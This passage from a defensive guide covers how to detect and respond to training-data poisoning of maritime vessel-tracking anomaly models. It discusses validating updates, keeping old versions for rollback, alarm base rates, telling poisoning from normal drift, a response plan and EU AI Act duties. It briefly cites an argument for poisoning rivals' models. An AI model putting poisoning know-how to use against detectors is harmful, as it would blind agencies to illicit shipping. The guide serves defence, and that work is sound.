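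The team should also investigate any known offender whose risk score has fallen. Two model versions may score on different scales, so a better comparison is the share of trusted ordinary tracks that score at least as high as the offender's under each version. If that share rises from 0.5 to 6 per cent, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary tracks would now miss the offender.

The cause may be innocent. If lawful tankers have started waiting off the same terminal, doing so is now weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Analysts can find the new training tracks that most resemble the offender's and check some of them against satellite images. If the ships weren't there, the team should reject the update.

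A fixed test set can't cover a route that opened last month, so the old and new versions should also run side by side on live traffic for a few weeks. Tracks that only the old version flags are the most important to review, because targeted poisoning works by removing alarms. Someone who didn't train the new version should decide whether to approve it, and shouldn't treat a drop in alarms as a reason to do so.

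### Keeping old versions

To reverse a bad update, the team needs the old model file, its matching alarm threshold, the software that turned reports into tracks, and the frozen training data. A detector that learns from every new track has no separate releases, so its software should save a copy of the model regularly, such as once a day.

A team needs to keep old versions of its model for longer than false data is likely to go unnoticed. If false data went unnoticed for five months, as the false warship tracks did, a team that retrained monthly and kept only its last three versions could find that all three had learned from it.

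An older version of the model will probably raise more false alarms because its training data is less current, and it may also have been poisoned by earlier false data. Operators should rehearse switching to it and measure how many extra alarms this would cause.

### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms can be wrong even when a check is fairly accurate. In the Bosphorus tests, radio fingerprinting detected 88.8 per cent of unknown transmitters and wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of genuine traffic. Suppose an agency applies a check with those rates to 10,000 ships, 100 of which use an unknown transmitter. It would flag about 89 of those 100 ships and 525 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

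In general, if a share q of ships is deceptive, and the check flags a share d of deceptive ships and f of honest ones, the share of flags that are right is

dq / [dq + f(1 − q)]

If only 0.1 per cent of the ships used an unknown transmitter, about one flag in 60 would be correct. Raising the alarm threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but misses more real cases. The last two rows use stricter thresholds from *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*. These are best-case figures, because the paper chose the thresholds using the same traffic it tested them on.

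| False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Honest ships flagged | Flags that are right | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 89 | 525 | 14% | 11 |
| 2% | 74 | 198 | 27% | 26 |
| 1% | 64 | 99 | 39% | 36 |

The example also assumes one test per ship. Each test in the study used 50 messages, or about two to eight minutes of traffic, so a ship under way all day could go through 180 to 720 tests. At a false alarm rate of 5.3 per cent, an average honest ship would set off between 10 and 38 false alarms a day. Operators could require several alarms in a row, but this would help less than it would if the tests were independent, because results from the same ship tend to be similar.

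Performance would probably also be worse with thousands of enrolled ships than with the study's 35, because an unknown transmitter is more likely to resemble an enrolled one when there are more of them. The test separated unknown transmitters from enrolled ones better when the researchers enrolled only ten ships.

### Choosing which flags to investigate

Reviewing 614 flags at 15 minutes each would take one analyst about four working weeks. Automatic checks that take almost no effort, such as looking up the ship in a registry or searching the archive for a replayed voyage, should therefore come first.

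A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose it confirms 80 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the honest ships. About 71 real cases and 26 honest ships would remain flagged, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be right. Two checks that use the same AIS positions are less likely to achieve this, because one false report can cause both to fail.

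Analysts should choose evidence that can settle the specific doubt. A satellite image is worth buying if a large ship may be reporting a false position, especially in quiet waters. It is less useful if the only problem is an unfamiliar transmitter, because the ship may be where it reports and just have a new transponder. The next port can inspect the equipment instead. A patrol makes sense when waiting could have serious consequences, for example if a ship slows down over a power cable or is about to leave the country's waters with a suspect cargo.

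A ship that has to carry AIS can sometimes lawfully switch it off. International guidelines let the captain do this if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example near pirates. They also ask the crew to record it in the logbook, so an inspector can ask to see the entry.

False positions are harder to excuse unless the crew is a victim of GPS spoofing or is hiding from attack, and a crew hiding from attack may still be carrying illegal cargo. The reason for a false track matters when officials decide whether to penalise the crew, but the track should stay out of the ordinary training data either way.

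The choice of which ships to investigate also affects later versions of the model. If analysts check only flagged ships and label all the rest as ordinary, every illicit voyage the model misses enters the next training set mislabeled as ordinary. Developers should label unchecked voyages "unknown" instead. The agency should also image or inspect some randomly chosen ships that the model didn't flag, to estimate how many illicit voyages it misses.

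### Telling poisoning from ordinary drift

Shipping patterns change constantly, and a model retrained on new traffic should change with them. Poisoning produces the same signs, such as fewer alarms on a route or lower scores for a certain kind of voyage. The speed of the change doesn't show whether poisoning caused it, because events like lockdowns can shift legitimate traffic abruptly and a careful attacker will alter the data slowly.

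Analysts should first find out whether the traffic or the model has changed. Suppose the old version of the model raises 12 alarms per 1,000 tracks on both last year's traffic and this year's, while the new version raises 7 on both. The model has changed, because the new version raises fewer alarms on the same tracks. If the old version raised fewer alarms on this year's tracks than on last year's, ships would be reporting different behaviour, which could mean new trade patterns or better evasion.

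If the model has changed, the next step is to check whether the voyages it learned from took place. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, describes a similar problem on naval vessels, where a camera may lose picture quality because of fog, dirt or malware. Wright recommends comparing different sensors and looking at how quickly the fault began and whether the sensor is recovering. These methods are for equipment, but comparing sources also works for traffic data. If AIS shows tankers gathering at a new anchorage, the change is probably real if satellite images and port records agree, and probably not if only AIS shows it.

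Real changes in trade tend to affect many unrelated companies and appear in several providers' data. A change that comes mainly from one operator, receiver or provider is more suspicious. The team can retrain the model without that source and see whether the missing alarms return. Even if the alarms return, the source may have contributed genuine voyages of a new kind, so the team still has to check some of the source's tracks.

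Monitoring software can detect a change without identifying its cause. In the Bosphorus tests, each genuine message should have changed the fingerprint detector's running total by about −1.35 on average. After at least ten days, the average was −0.74, a sign that the threshold needed resetting. An impostor already among the genuine ships could also shift this average. The researchers suggest resetting the threshold using traffic from several separate periods and comparing the results, which could expose an impostor who was active in only one of them.

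These tests can't show whether anyone meant to poison the model, but the technical repair is the same either way.

### Responding to suspected poisoning

The team should agree in advance who can suspend a model. If a serious loss of detection seems likely, that person should switch to an older version while the investigation continues. The full response has seven steps:

1. Stop all updates and preserve the evidence. The team copies the raw messages, labels, model versions and logs, and records their hashes. It has to do this before any cleaning, which could remove technical signs of forgery, and before a provider corrects its own archive.
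2. Find when the change began. Analysts run the saved versions on the same confirmed cases. If a single update caused the damage, they can find it among 12 monthly versions in four tests by halving the range each time. Running all 12 takes longer but also reveals a gradual decline.
3. Find the source. The team examines the data added before the change, and retrains without one source at a time.
4. Return to a version trained before the suspect data arrived. A later version that happens to pass the tests may still be damaged.
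5. Review the voyages that the suspect model cleared. Analysts can start with those that the clean version flags, since some of the ships may still be within reach.
6. Retrain on the cleaned data and repeat the whole approval process. The newly discovered deception joins the confirmed cases for future tests.
7. Warn other users of the same data, even if the cause is still uncertain.

Techniques for removing poison from a finished model include pruning parts of it and making it "unlearn" certain examples. Hershkovitz considers these immature and costly, so retraining from clean data is safer if the team can afford it. Tracing an attack to its author is equally doubtful, according to the primer, so a team shouldn't wait to learn who was responsible before restoring a clean version.

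A warning should give the dates, the ship identities, the receivers and any technical pattern that others can search for. Global Fishing Watch found most of the false warship tracks by searching for such a pattern. The warning should distinguish confirmed facts from suspicions and leave out alarm thresholds, because these would help an attacker. If the team suspects an insider at the data provider, it should contact the national cybersecurity authority before the provider's ordinary support desk.

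### Trusting the model too much or too little

A low score means only that a voyage resembles what the model learned as ordinary. How much it should reassure an analyst depends on what else is known about the ship. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a tanker is using a false identity at 30 per cent, and a check with the same error rates as before raises no alarm. The chance falls to about 5 per cent, which may still justify an inspection. If poisoning had cut the check's detection rate to 30 per cent without changing its false-alarm rate, the analyst would see the same clean result, but the chance of a false identity would be about 24 per cent.

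Hershkovitz warns that people who treat AI output as authoritative rather than probabilistic can amplify its errors and reinforce groupthink. A display could counter this by showing the detection rate for the route, the number of confirmed cases used to calculate that rate, and the date of the last test. It could also use the label "no alarm" instead of "cleared".

It is also a mistake to abandon the system as soon as someone suspects poisoning. At 15 minutes per ship, checking 10,000 ships by hand would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one analyst. An attacker could benefit from that delay without poisoning anything. Conti relies on this effect in arguing for poisoning rivals' models.

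Taking the model only partly out of use is usually better. If targeted poisoning has made it miss illicit voyages, the alarms it still raises remain useful, but the lack of an alarm is no longer reassuring. The agency can keep investigating alarms. In the affected area, it can stop using low scores to rule ships out and rely more on fixed physical checks and an older version of the model. Similarly, Wright explains that international safety rules require that if one part of a ship's integrated navigation system fails, the crew can still operate the others separately.

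Exercises can show whether a team tends to clear deceptive voyages or detain honest ships. Hershkovitz recommends testing how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. An exercise could give one group a deliberately weakened model and another a sound one, then compare how many mistakes of each kind the groups make. The exercise tracks must stay out of the real archive.

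### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, as would happen if a model were trained on its own missed cases.

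According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Systems in service before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

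Many maritime systems will fall outside these duties. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That probably exempts a navy's own model, and perhaps Nordic Warden. The exemption might not cover a coast guard using the same model for ordinary policing. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice.

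Article 15 also applies to a civilian system only if the system counts as high-risk. The border-control entries in Annex III concern people, not ships. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exclude a system on a border agency's vessel that only prevents collisions, but include one with the same sensors that prompts border-control action against people. The GeoAI and the Law Newsletter reports that this would hold both on the high seas and in territorial waters. The guidelines are not binding. A model that only ranks tankers for sanctions checks seems to fall outside the border-control entries, though a coast guard would also have to check the separate law-enforcement entries.

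Even where Article 15 applies, it doesn't specify how many false tracks a model must withstand or prescribe a test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article. The Act's documentation rules are more concrete. They require dated and signed test reports, including reports on changes planned in advance, and a description of where the training data came from.

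An agency can put stricter terms in its contracts whether or not the Act applies. It could require a supplier to report suspect data within a few days, keep earlier versions available, and hand over the records needed to trace a false track to its source.
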